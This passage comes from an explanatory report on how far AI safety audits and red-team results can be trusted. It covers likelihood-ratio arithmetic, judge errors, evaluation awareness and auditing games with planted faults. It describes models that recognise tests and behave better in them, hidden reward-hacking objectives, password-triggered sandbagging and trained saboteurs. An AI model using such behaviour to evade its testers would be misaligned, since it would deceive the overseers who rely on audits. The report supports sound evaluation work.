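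A rival, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites failed. Edelman concludes that its seal had some positive value, but the evidence is thin. The difference could be chance, and among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, his estimate for BBBOnLine is also negative, though uncertain. BBBOnLine's careful reviews created a backlog, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

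Stricter certification doesn't have to shrink a market. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, studied a change that made eBay's quality label for sellers harder to get. More new sellers entered afterwards, especially in the markets where more existing sellers had lost the label. The stricter label attracted more sellers of both very high and very low quality.

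SiteAdvisor could easily check a seal's worth because junk mail arrives within days and anyone can count it. Outsiders can test a public AI model in a similar way, but not an unreleased model or a developer's internal precautions, where they would learn the most from a certificate.

### Ratings of structured debt before 2008

Credit-rating agencies faced a similar conflict of interest, with much more money involved, when they rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle many debts and sell claims on the bundle in slices. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on an agency where one team rated CDOs and worked closely with the business side, while another monitored the CDOs afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. People inside the agency could therefore see more of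 the risk than its ratings showed, so a lack of skill does not fully explain the bad ratings.

Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. The study covered company ratings, so it does not directly measure what went wrong with CDOs, but it supports the models in which agencies inflate ratings to win business. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required issuers to pay upfront, which is one of the remedies that Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro recommend.

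Like credit rating agencies, AI auditors assess complex products and depend on a few large clients, but they have no equivalent to a record of defaults. A borrower eventually repays or doesn't, so with thousands of rated bonds researchers can see which agency was too generous.

### Competition for customers who want to pass

Vehicle-emissions testing suggests that competition makes inspectors more lenient when customers want leniency. In many American states, drivers choose and pay a licensed private garage to test their car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of the cars they tested, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) found that California drivers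 were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

Neither researcher could assign competitors at random, and areas with more competitors may differ in other ways. But the results are consistent with those from the German garages in the previous section, where more competition went with less fraud, because the two groups of customers wanted different things. The garages' customers wanted a working car at a fair price, while New York's drivers wanted a pass, and competition gave both groups more of what they wanted. More AI auditors would therefore help a developer that wants to find faults, but could make things worse if the developer wants a certificate.

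AI auditing has far fewer firms than the emissions-testing market, so a developer has fewer lenient auditors to choose from. But an AI auditor that displeases a large developer may lose a big share of its income, while a garage that fails one car loses one customer out of hundreds. Emissions tests also produce a physical measurement that an inspector can repeat, and that alone did not keep the garages strict.

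### Inspecting the auditors

Financial auditing is closer to the case that could not be tested in Gujarat, where clients still choose and pay their auditors but someone checks the work. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides which firms may audit US-listed companies, inspects samples of those firms' audits and can fine the firms.

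*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their governments refused to allow it. Auditors who were open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups had not differed in these ways before the inspections began.

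This suggests that checks can help even when the auditee pays the auditor. The evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, partly because researchers had no true set of accounts to compare with the audited one. An auditor worried about inspections might also give more warnings simply to protect itself.

Publishing the inspection results seems to have had less effect. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies did not treat the PCAOB's public reports as a useful signal of audit quality. The law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year, so the reports omit some of what a client would most want to know. Inspections also depend on surprise. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised their files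 in advance.

PCAOB inspectors mainly review how the auditor reached its opinion and do not redo the whole audit. That method could suit AI, where a reviewer may not know the right answer but can see whether the red team tried 300 different attacks or 300 rewordings of ten. The method requires good records and an agreed standard for competent work, and AI auditing has little agreement on what that standard should be.

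AI safety auditing may require a larger role for government than accounting has. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American audit regimes, including the one for company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, and the risks were uncertain or could seriously harm outsiders. Aviation is one example, while private auditors do most of the checking of radio devices. Safety tests of advanced AI models look more like aviation on all these counts. But the comparison covers who does the auditing, not how well it works.

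### When a good name is worth protecting

Reputation kept some auditors honest in Gujarat's old system. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used the back-checks to grade 17 auditors whom factories had hired directly. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, though some of those gaps could be due to chance. The worst was off by about 1.5 standard deviations, while the best were roughly accurate. It is surprising that accurate auditors survived when most clients wanted low readings.

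Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner factories hired accurate auditors to prove to the regulator that they were clean. A factory whose auditor was at the 75th percentile for accuracy faced 22% fewer costly sanctions than one whose auditor was at the 25th. The more accurate auditor also earned about 12% more per audit, but with so few auditors that difference could easily be chance. The head of the regulator said that his staff could tell the good auditors from the bad ones. They read reports from all the auditors year after year and ran their own inspections, which is experience that no buyer of AI systems has with AI auditors yet.

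Arthur Andersen had much more to lose, because it was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Its client Enron collapsed in December 2001, and in January 2002 Andersen admitted that staff had destroyed Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm in March, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

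Andersen's collapse shows that an auditor can lose its whole business, as the reputation model requires. But that threat had not made Andersen careful enough with Enron, which paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Earlier trouble had not driven its clients away either. Andersen remained one of the big five after paying a $7 million penalty in 2001 over its audits of Waste Management.

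It is also unclear how much of Andersen's final punishment was a loss of reputation. Clients had good reason to leave a firm that might lose its licence, whatever they thought of its work. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell after the shredding became public, as if investors had lost faith in those clients' accounts. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) argued that other news explained much of the fall, partly because Andersen had many clients in the energy industry. In AI audits, too, bad work takes a long time to be exposed, and a young audit firm has less future income to protect than Andersen had.

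Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms in a single online market*, examined when reputation can replace outside checks in much smaller transactions. They analysed 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon trading cards, whose value depends heavily on condition. Sellers paid an outside company to grade the card in 4% of listings, graded it themselves for free in 33%, and made no claim in the rest. Sellers with good reputations were more likely to grade cards themselves, and expensive cards were more likely to have an outside grade. A better reputation raised the price of self-graded cards. It did not raise the price of cards with an outside grade and seemed to lower it, which the researchers had not expected.

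They explain most of this with a simple model. A good card is worth V and a bad one nothing. Without any claim, buyers pay π₀V, where π₀ is the share of good cards. A seller who falsely calls a bad card good gains V − π₀V but loses φρ in future business, where ρ is the seller's reputation and φ is how much a lie damages it. Reputation therefore keeps the seller honest only if

V < φρ / (1 − π₀)

With the researchers' illustrative values of π₀ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, and an outside grade that costs 0.2, a seller with a perfect reputation (ρ = 1) is believable up to a value of 0.71 and, if the card is good, prefers an outside grade above 1.0. For a seller with half that reputation, the thresholds are 0.36 and 0.64. Between the two thresholds, buyers only partly believe the seller.

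The model assumes that buyers always discover a false claim, which is reasonable when they will soon hold the card themselves. If they discovered only 2% of lies, even a perfect reputation would support honest claims only up to about 0.014. AI audits combine high stakes with a low chance of discovery, so by this reasoning a developer's or auditor's word is worth little without an outside check. But the model also assumes that an outside grader never gives a bad card a good grade, and that assumption did not hold for TRUSTe or the credit-rating agencies.

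## What a red-team result can and cannot prove

The hospital's committee has a report of 300 attacks, none of which succeeded. If the auditor is honest and every number in the report is true, the committee can calculate how much the result should change its mind about each risk, which for some risks is hardly at all.

The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. A ratio of 1/10 means the result cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a tenth. The hospital's year without an incident had a ratio of 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, which is why the committee learned so little from it.

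### The weight of a clean result

Let p be the chance that any one attack succeeds. The attack fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To weigh a clean result, choose a worrying rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀, and divide one probability by the other:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

If the committee wants to tell a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, its 300 failed attacks give a likelihood ratio of 0.066. A committee that initially thought the two rates equally likely should lower the chance of the worse one from 50% to about 6%. But if it worries about a rate of 0.1% and would accept 0.01%, the same attacks give a ratio of 0.76, and the chance of the worse rate falls only from 50% to 43%.

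*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula to a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public collection of harmful requests. If all 520 come back clean, the likelihood ratio between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000 is 0.77, which barely separates them. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, however, 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate.

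The better system is twice as safe in both cases, but the number of failures the tester should expect is very different. For small rates the ratio is close to e^(−n(p₁ − p₀)), so a reader can multiply the number of attacks by the gap between the two rates. The product is the number of extra failures to expect from the worse system, which is about a quarter of a failure for the 520 prompts and more than two for the 458 prompts.

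The number of attacks needed grows in proportion as the harm gets rarer. Shifting the odds tenfold from a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 toward one of 1 in 2,000 takes 4,602 clean prompts, and if both rates are ten times lower it takes about 46,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Such sets can be large enough for common harms but are far too small for rare catastrophic ones. When the worse rate is below roughly 1 in 70,000 and the alternative is half as high, even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve the odds of the worse rate, so a developer would need some other kind of evidence.

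How much evidence the committee needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose it starts from even odds and thinks that buying an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. It should then buy only if the test result is at most 1/100 as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one. That takes 915 attacks with no successes if attacks succeed 1% of the time on an unsafe system and 0.5% on a safe one, and about 92,000 if the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000.

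Readers who don't want to pick two rates can use a simpler rule. If n attacks all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. The chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the hospital's 300 attacks, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, all 300 attacks would fail less than one time in 20. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%.

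The bound applies to each kind of harm separately. The hospital's auditor looked for leaked patient records and dangerous doses. If it made 150 attempts at each, the bound for each is 2%.

This arithmetic treats the attacks as independent. If the auditor produced the 300 attacks by rewording ten attacks thirty times each, the versions of each attack will tend to succeed or fail together. A standard approximate correction divides the number of attacks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each attack and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number of attacks from 300 to 77 and raises the bound from 1% to about 4%. If the versions always succeed or fail together, the auditor has in effect made only ten attacks, and the bound is about 26%.

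Even a large test can contain fewer independent trials than queries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an automated test of about 100,000 queries built from about 750 starting instructions. With no failures, 100,000 independent trials would put an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate, while 750 would put it at 1 in 250. The bound for this design lies somewhere between the two. Anthropic warns that a low score is not a strong guarantee and that the test is certain to miss some very rare failures.

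A clean result is also evidence only about the kinds of attack the auditor tried. If the discharge system recommends a fatal dose only for patients on two particular drugs, and none of the 300 attacks mentions both, the result gives no upper bound on how often such patients will get that dose. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

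Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from a security vendor's laboratory, so readers should recheck it before relying on it. The core arithmetic is standard (the 3/n rule goes back to at least 1983), and recalculating gives the same figures for 520 and 458 prompts, but the harm rates are assumptions.

One headline claim in the paper is easy to misread. Kaur writes that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed failure. A system with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate of 0.5%. The claim therefore compares two results that both favor the lower rate, although one working attack still proves that the system has a fault.

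### When a skilled attacker is worth thousands of prompts

A good red team adapts its approach to the system's responses rather than only working through a list. The same formula works if we count the whole campaign as one trial, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one trial.

Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then one-ninth as likely if the system is unsafe as if it is safe. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, all with clean results, to give equally strong evidence that a system fails on 1 in 2,000 prompts rather than 1 in 1,000.

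Suppose a different team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones. Its failure is only 1.5 times as likely against a safe system as against an unsafe one, and five failed campaigns in a row are weaker evidence than one by the first team. If it broke 90% of both, its failure would be no evidence. The team's successes don't help the hospital choose between systems either, because it would probably have broken any of them. They do help the developer, who can fix the flaws it finds. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real teams.

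A skilled attacker is therefore more useful than many prompts only if the attack separates safe systems from unsafe ones, and the success rate on one system can't show whether it does. The auditor needs the method's success rate on both a system with a known fault and one that is acceptably safe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models with known faults but almost never report how their red teams do against them. Tests with planted faults, the subject of the next section, can supply the first rate. The second is harder to get because someone must first establish that the comparison system is safe.

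### Why two attack success rates are seldom comparable

Suppose the committee also has reports on two rival systems, one with an attack success rate of 4% and the other with 12%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is often no sound basis for concluding from such rates that one system is safer than the other.

They require both rates to estimate the same thing, which means the same kinds of attack goal, the same attacker resources and the same way of counting repeated tries. They also require each test to measure it accurately, using requests that really are harmful and a judge that can tell a success from a failure.

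Their main example is a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack on Meta's Llama 2 and 31% for a well-known rival attack. The researchers took one response to each harmful request when they tested the rival attack, but sampled 392 (eight at each of 49 model settings) when they tested their own. They then used software to select the most promising of the 392 and checked whether it was a success. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so most of the gap could come from the extra tries.

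Chouldechova and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model 160 plain requests, with no special attack, and collected 50 responses to each at a setting that makes answers more random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judging system. A real attacker can also try 50 times, so the 83% isn't wrong, but a committee should not compare it with a rate from a test that allowed one try.

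The requests can also be flawed. Those 160 requests came from the earlier study and were each meant to break the usage policies of major AI companies, yet one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate even though it is behaving reasonably.

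Then someone, or more often some program, has to decide which attacks succeeded. If the judge catches a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, a system with a true success rate of α gets an average reported rate of

tα + f(1 − α)

In one worked example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Its errors lower the reported rate to 46% for one system and raise it to 60% for the other.

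When harms are rare, false alarms can outnumber real successes. A judge that catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 1% of failed ones would turn a true success rate of 0.1% into a reported 1.1%. Missed successes weaken a clean result. If the judge catches only half of them, the hospital's 300 attacks with no reported success bound the true rate at 2% rather than 1%.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. It first reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and many of the others borrowed a definition or left it to the scoring software.

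The researchers then ran eight scoring methods on identical responses. One attack produced 520 responses from Llama 2 and 520 from the newer Llama 3, and the first author also labelled all of these by hand. By the hand count, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. Six of the eight scorers also put the models within a point of each other. The other two disagreed about which model was safer:

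| Scorer | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | Little difference |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | Llama 3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | Llama 2 |

The OpenAI gap remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but the HarmBench gap did not. The HarmBench classifier missed most of Llama 3's successes, nearly all of them misinformation such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool classifies the response without the request, and it flagged dozens of refusals, mostly of requests for help making bombs or other weapons.

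Scorers sometimes disagreed about what counts as harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two scorers flagged it for violence and two treated it as parody. Even a single scorer could give very different success rates depending on the cutoff. On a scale of 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

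Large differences held regardless of the scorer. With all eight scorers, a second attack, which alters the model's internals to stop it refusing, had a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than the first. But on the same Llama 3 responses to the first attack, the highest scorer's rate was four times the lowest, so the choice of scorer alone could explain the gap between the hospital's 4% and 12%. Wan and colleagues used only two models, both fairly old, and one person did all the labelling, so their results show that the choice of scorer can reverse a comparison, but not how often this happens.

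### When the model recognises the test

Even a well-measured result predicts what will happen in the hospital only if the system behaves there as it did in the test. It may not if the model has evaluation awareness, which is the ability to recognise that it is being tested. Such a model might behave better when it detects a test, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less when their software detected an emissions test.

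Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, show how an AI's ability to recognise tests changes what clean results prove. In their example, a company tests an AI coding assistant 1,000 times before using it. The company starts out thinking it equally likely that the assistant is trustworthy or that it will plant security holes. If an untrustworthy assistant plants a hole in 1% of tasks, whether or not they are tests, 1,000 clean tests cut the odds that it is untrustworthy to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it recognises every test and behaves perfectly in all of them, both kinds of assistant are certain to pass. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds stay even however many clean tests the company runs.

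Tests keep much of their value if the assistant cannot tell them from real work. In the simplest version of the model, an untrustworthy assistant then does best by planting a hole about once in 1,000 tasks. At that rate it has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it plants about ten holes in real use, compared with 100 at the original rate. But an assistant that sometimes sees an unmistakable sign of real work may do best to behave well until the sign appears, in which case extra tests will not catch it.

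Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The study did not measure whether models notice tests unprompted or change their behaviour.

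The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which suppressing some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and co-authors in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. Anthropic concluded from its own experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 that awareness may modestly reduce bad behaviour in tests, and that a much less aware model would have looked only slightly worse.

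Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Apollo, an outside evaluator that tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. According to a summary that Apollo helped write for the system card, Apollo received access to one early version on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo believed that learning much more would require substantial further experiments and a significant amount of time. According to the summary, the testing should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

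Apollo had in effect judged that its test results had a likelihood ratio close to 1. A less careful auditor could truthfully have reported that the same tests found no egregious misalignment.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of the same model for three working days and reported no sabotage of safety research, with the caveat that evaluation awareness complicated the finding. In its tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. Yet when the institute asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. An auditor who counts only how often a model mentions evaluation may therefore be falsely reassured. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied had internal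 signals that separated test prompts from real ones.

Apollo Research declined to assess only one of the 16 entries on its list, Opus 4.6. In May 2026 it published findings on Meta's Muse Spark, even though that model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen. In July it reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. A relative finding like this is safer than an absolute one, but it is still misleading if the newer model is better at recognising tests.

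### What a report has to state

A reader can do these calculations only if the auditor supplies the inputs. Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, most of them statistical, but it has no separate field for the attackers' hours or the safeguards in place. Wan and colleagues ask for the scoring criterion, the cutoff and a check against hand labels, and Chouldechova and colleagues want the judge's error rates for each system. A workable minimum for a non-expert draws on all three:

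| Item | What the auditor should state | What the reader cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Each danger separately, with its own results | Apply the 3/n rule to the danger that matters |
| Trials | Attempts, successes, tries per goal, and how many attacks were rewordings | Weigh a clean result |
| Attackers | Their skills, hours, tools and access | Tell a serious campaign from a quick one |
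| Reference results | How often the same method broke a faulty system and a sound one | Judge what the team's failure is worth |
| Scoring rule | What counted as success, who or what judged it, the cutoff and the error rate | Compare the result with any other |
| System | The exact model version, settings and test dates | Tell whether the result covers the product on sale |
| Safeguards | Which filters and monitors were on | Tell what the model can do from what customers will meet |
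| Test recognition | Any signs of it, and how the auditor looked for them | Decide whether good behaviour will continue in use |

What counts as one trial matters as much as the number of trials. Kaur points out that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, although the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. The card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

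A usable paragraph for the hospital could be short. It might state that a pharmacist and two security specialists spent 120 hours in March attacking version 4.2 with its output filter on. They made 150 unrelated attempts to make it give a dangerous dose, and a second pharmacist checked every answer and found no dangerous doses. With the same methods, the same team had found a planted dosing fault in four of five test systems and raised one false alarm on five sound ones. The committee could then put an upper limit of 2% on the success rate of such attacks, give the team some credit for skill, and see that the version tested was not the one it was about to buy.

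## Testing the auditors themselves

To test an auditor, someone can hide a known fault in a model, give the model to the auditor without revealing the fault, and check whether the auditor finds it. With five planted dosing faults, for example, the test might show that a red team finds four. Unlike the back-checks in Gujarat, this test doesn't rely on a second measurement, because the tester already knows the right answer.

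### Human teams and planted faults

Researchers call this kind of test an auditing game. In a well-known 2025 example, Marks and co-authors trained a language model to pursue an objective based on reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model instead of doing what its designers wanted. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

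Three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Repeating the game with the same people would not narrow that range. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors cannot replay a game once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is nearly impossible.

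A fair test also has to include sound models, to count false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included some sound models designed to look as if they were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do. One team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, which let the researchers confirm that the models had the ability. The other three were sound but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

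The auditing team of three or four people had 160 person-hours. It read the models' answers, tried different prompts and used detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three sound models. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved sound models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

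The test was deliberately hard because the people who built the models were trying to defeat the auditors, as a malicious developer might. Taylor and colleagues also say that one auditing team and so few models are not enough to establish a general detection rate. Still, the auditors' accusations in the first phase were useless, even though the auditors were specialists and had more time than many real evaluations allow.

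Anthropic's internal audit did far better on an easier test. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes three models that Anthropic trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to distinguish the three saboteurs from two sound models, and he classified all five correctly.

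The automated auditor's reports and scores exposed only one of the three. It had recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were obscured when scores were averaged over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder problems. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A buyer who sees only an auditor's summary could therefore miss a fault that appears in the auditor's records.

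### Scoring automated auditors

An AI auditor can start every investigation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can run it thousands of times. Anthropic first tried this on the game from Marks and co-authors. Its investigating agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one. A different agent, which holds many probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the suspicious conversations.

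AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations on AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on examples of it and others on documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

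The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many pieces of text for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. One white-box tool, which altered the suspect model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the rate to 22.3%. Models altered this way often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

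The method the researchers used to plant the behaviour affected the agent's success rate about as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. An audit firm could therefore advertise a detection rate above 50% or one near 20% with the same staff and methods, depending on which models it chose for the test.

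The scoring was also generous. It allowed ten guesses, which is too many for a real report because a developer would have to investigate nine false alarms to find one real fault. Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

### Why a planted fault may be a poor guide

Natural faults arise by accident during a long training process, but researchers usually plant test faults afterwards in a short burst of extra training, which can leave traces that make them easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 small models and seven training techniques. The planting method strongly affected how easily white-box tools found a behaviour, even after the researchers controlled for how strongly the model showed it. The tools often had more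 trouble when the researchers mixed the planted behaviour into a more realistic training process. Detection rates for faults planted in the usual way may therefore be too high to represent natural faults.

Auditors' scores on these tests can also be too low. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour in a model often damages the model's other abilities. One group of published models had learned to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. Some of them gave no explanation when asked for one. An auditor who questions such a model may fail because it can barely hold a conversation, a problem that auditors of commercial systems don't face. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models more gently, one white-box tool's results improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability.

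Wang and colleagues also built test models with biases that a hospital might care about. One leans towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, and another towards lower doses when the patient is Asian. They released these models publicly, so an audit firm could practise on them, but it could also tune its methods to them. A serious test therefore needs faults that no auditor has seen.

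All of these auditors knew they were being tested, and may have tried harder than they would on a routine contract. The undercover customers who visited dentists and computer shops avoided this problem. A developer could do the same by secretly including a doctored model in an ordinary engagement, but none of these audit studies tried it.

Planted faults are most useful for exposing bad auditors. If most firms find a fault and one doesn't, that firm should explain why it missed it. A firm that finds the fault has shown only that it can find that sort of fault in that sort of model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that evaluation results show much beyond the specific settings tested, and the same applies to tests of auditors.

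### Repeating the same attack

An auditor may find a fault in one test and miss it in the next. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured how often this happens with automated penetration tests, in which an AI model tries to break into a computer system with the owner's permission. The target was a server with three deliberately weak services. Four AI models each attacked it 100 times with the same instructions. The table shows how many runs broke into none, one, two or all three of the services.

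| Attacking model | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 |

A client who bought a single run from the weakest attacker, qwen, would have had a one-in-five chance of receiving a report with no break-ins on a server with three vulnerable services. In 52 of its runs, qwen output a message that it had finished before it had broken into all three, so a client who bought one of those runs would have read that the testing was complete. If the runs are independent, a 95% chance that at least one breaks into all three services requires 11 runs with qwen, four with GPT-4o-mini and two with Gemini.

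An outage at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's runs, and the other 61 all succeeded. In an earlier draft, Erdem had counted the error messages as refusals and reported that Claude refused to attack 42% of the time. A full check of the logs revealed the mistake. An auditor who made the same mistake while testing a customer's system would report a failed connection as good behaviour.

These models are small or old by late 2026 standards, and the target was easy, so the percentages won't carry over to a current audit. Claude also ran at a more random setting than the others. The need for many runs is a more durable lesson. Erdem cites a survey that found studies of AI attackers typically run each model one to ten times. Even 100 runs leave an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. Variation probably matters more in complicated audits. Anka Reuel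 told NPR that each step from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then several interacting agents, adds sources of variance.

Repetition can't expose a blind spot, though. A tool that misses the same fault every time looks perfectly consistent.

### What a second assessor adds

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on August 27. Each company switched off some of its outer safety filters for the tests.

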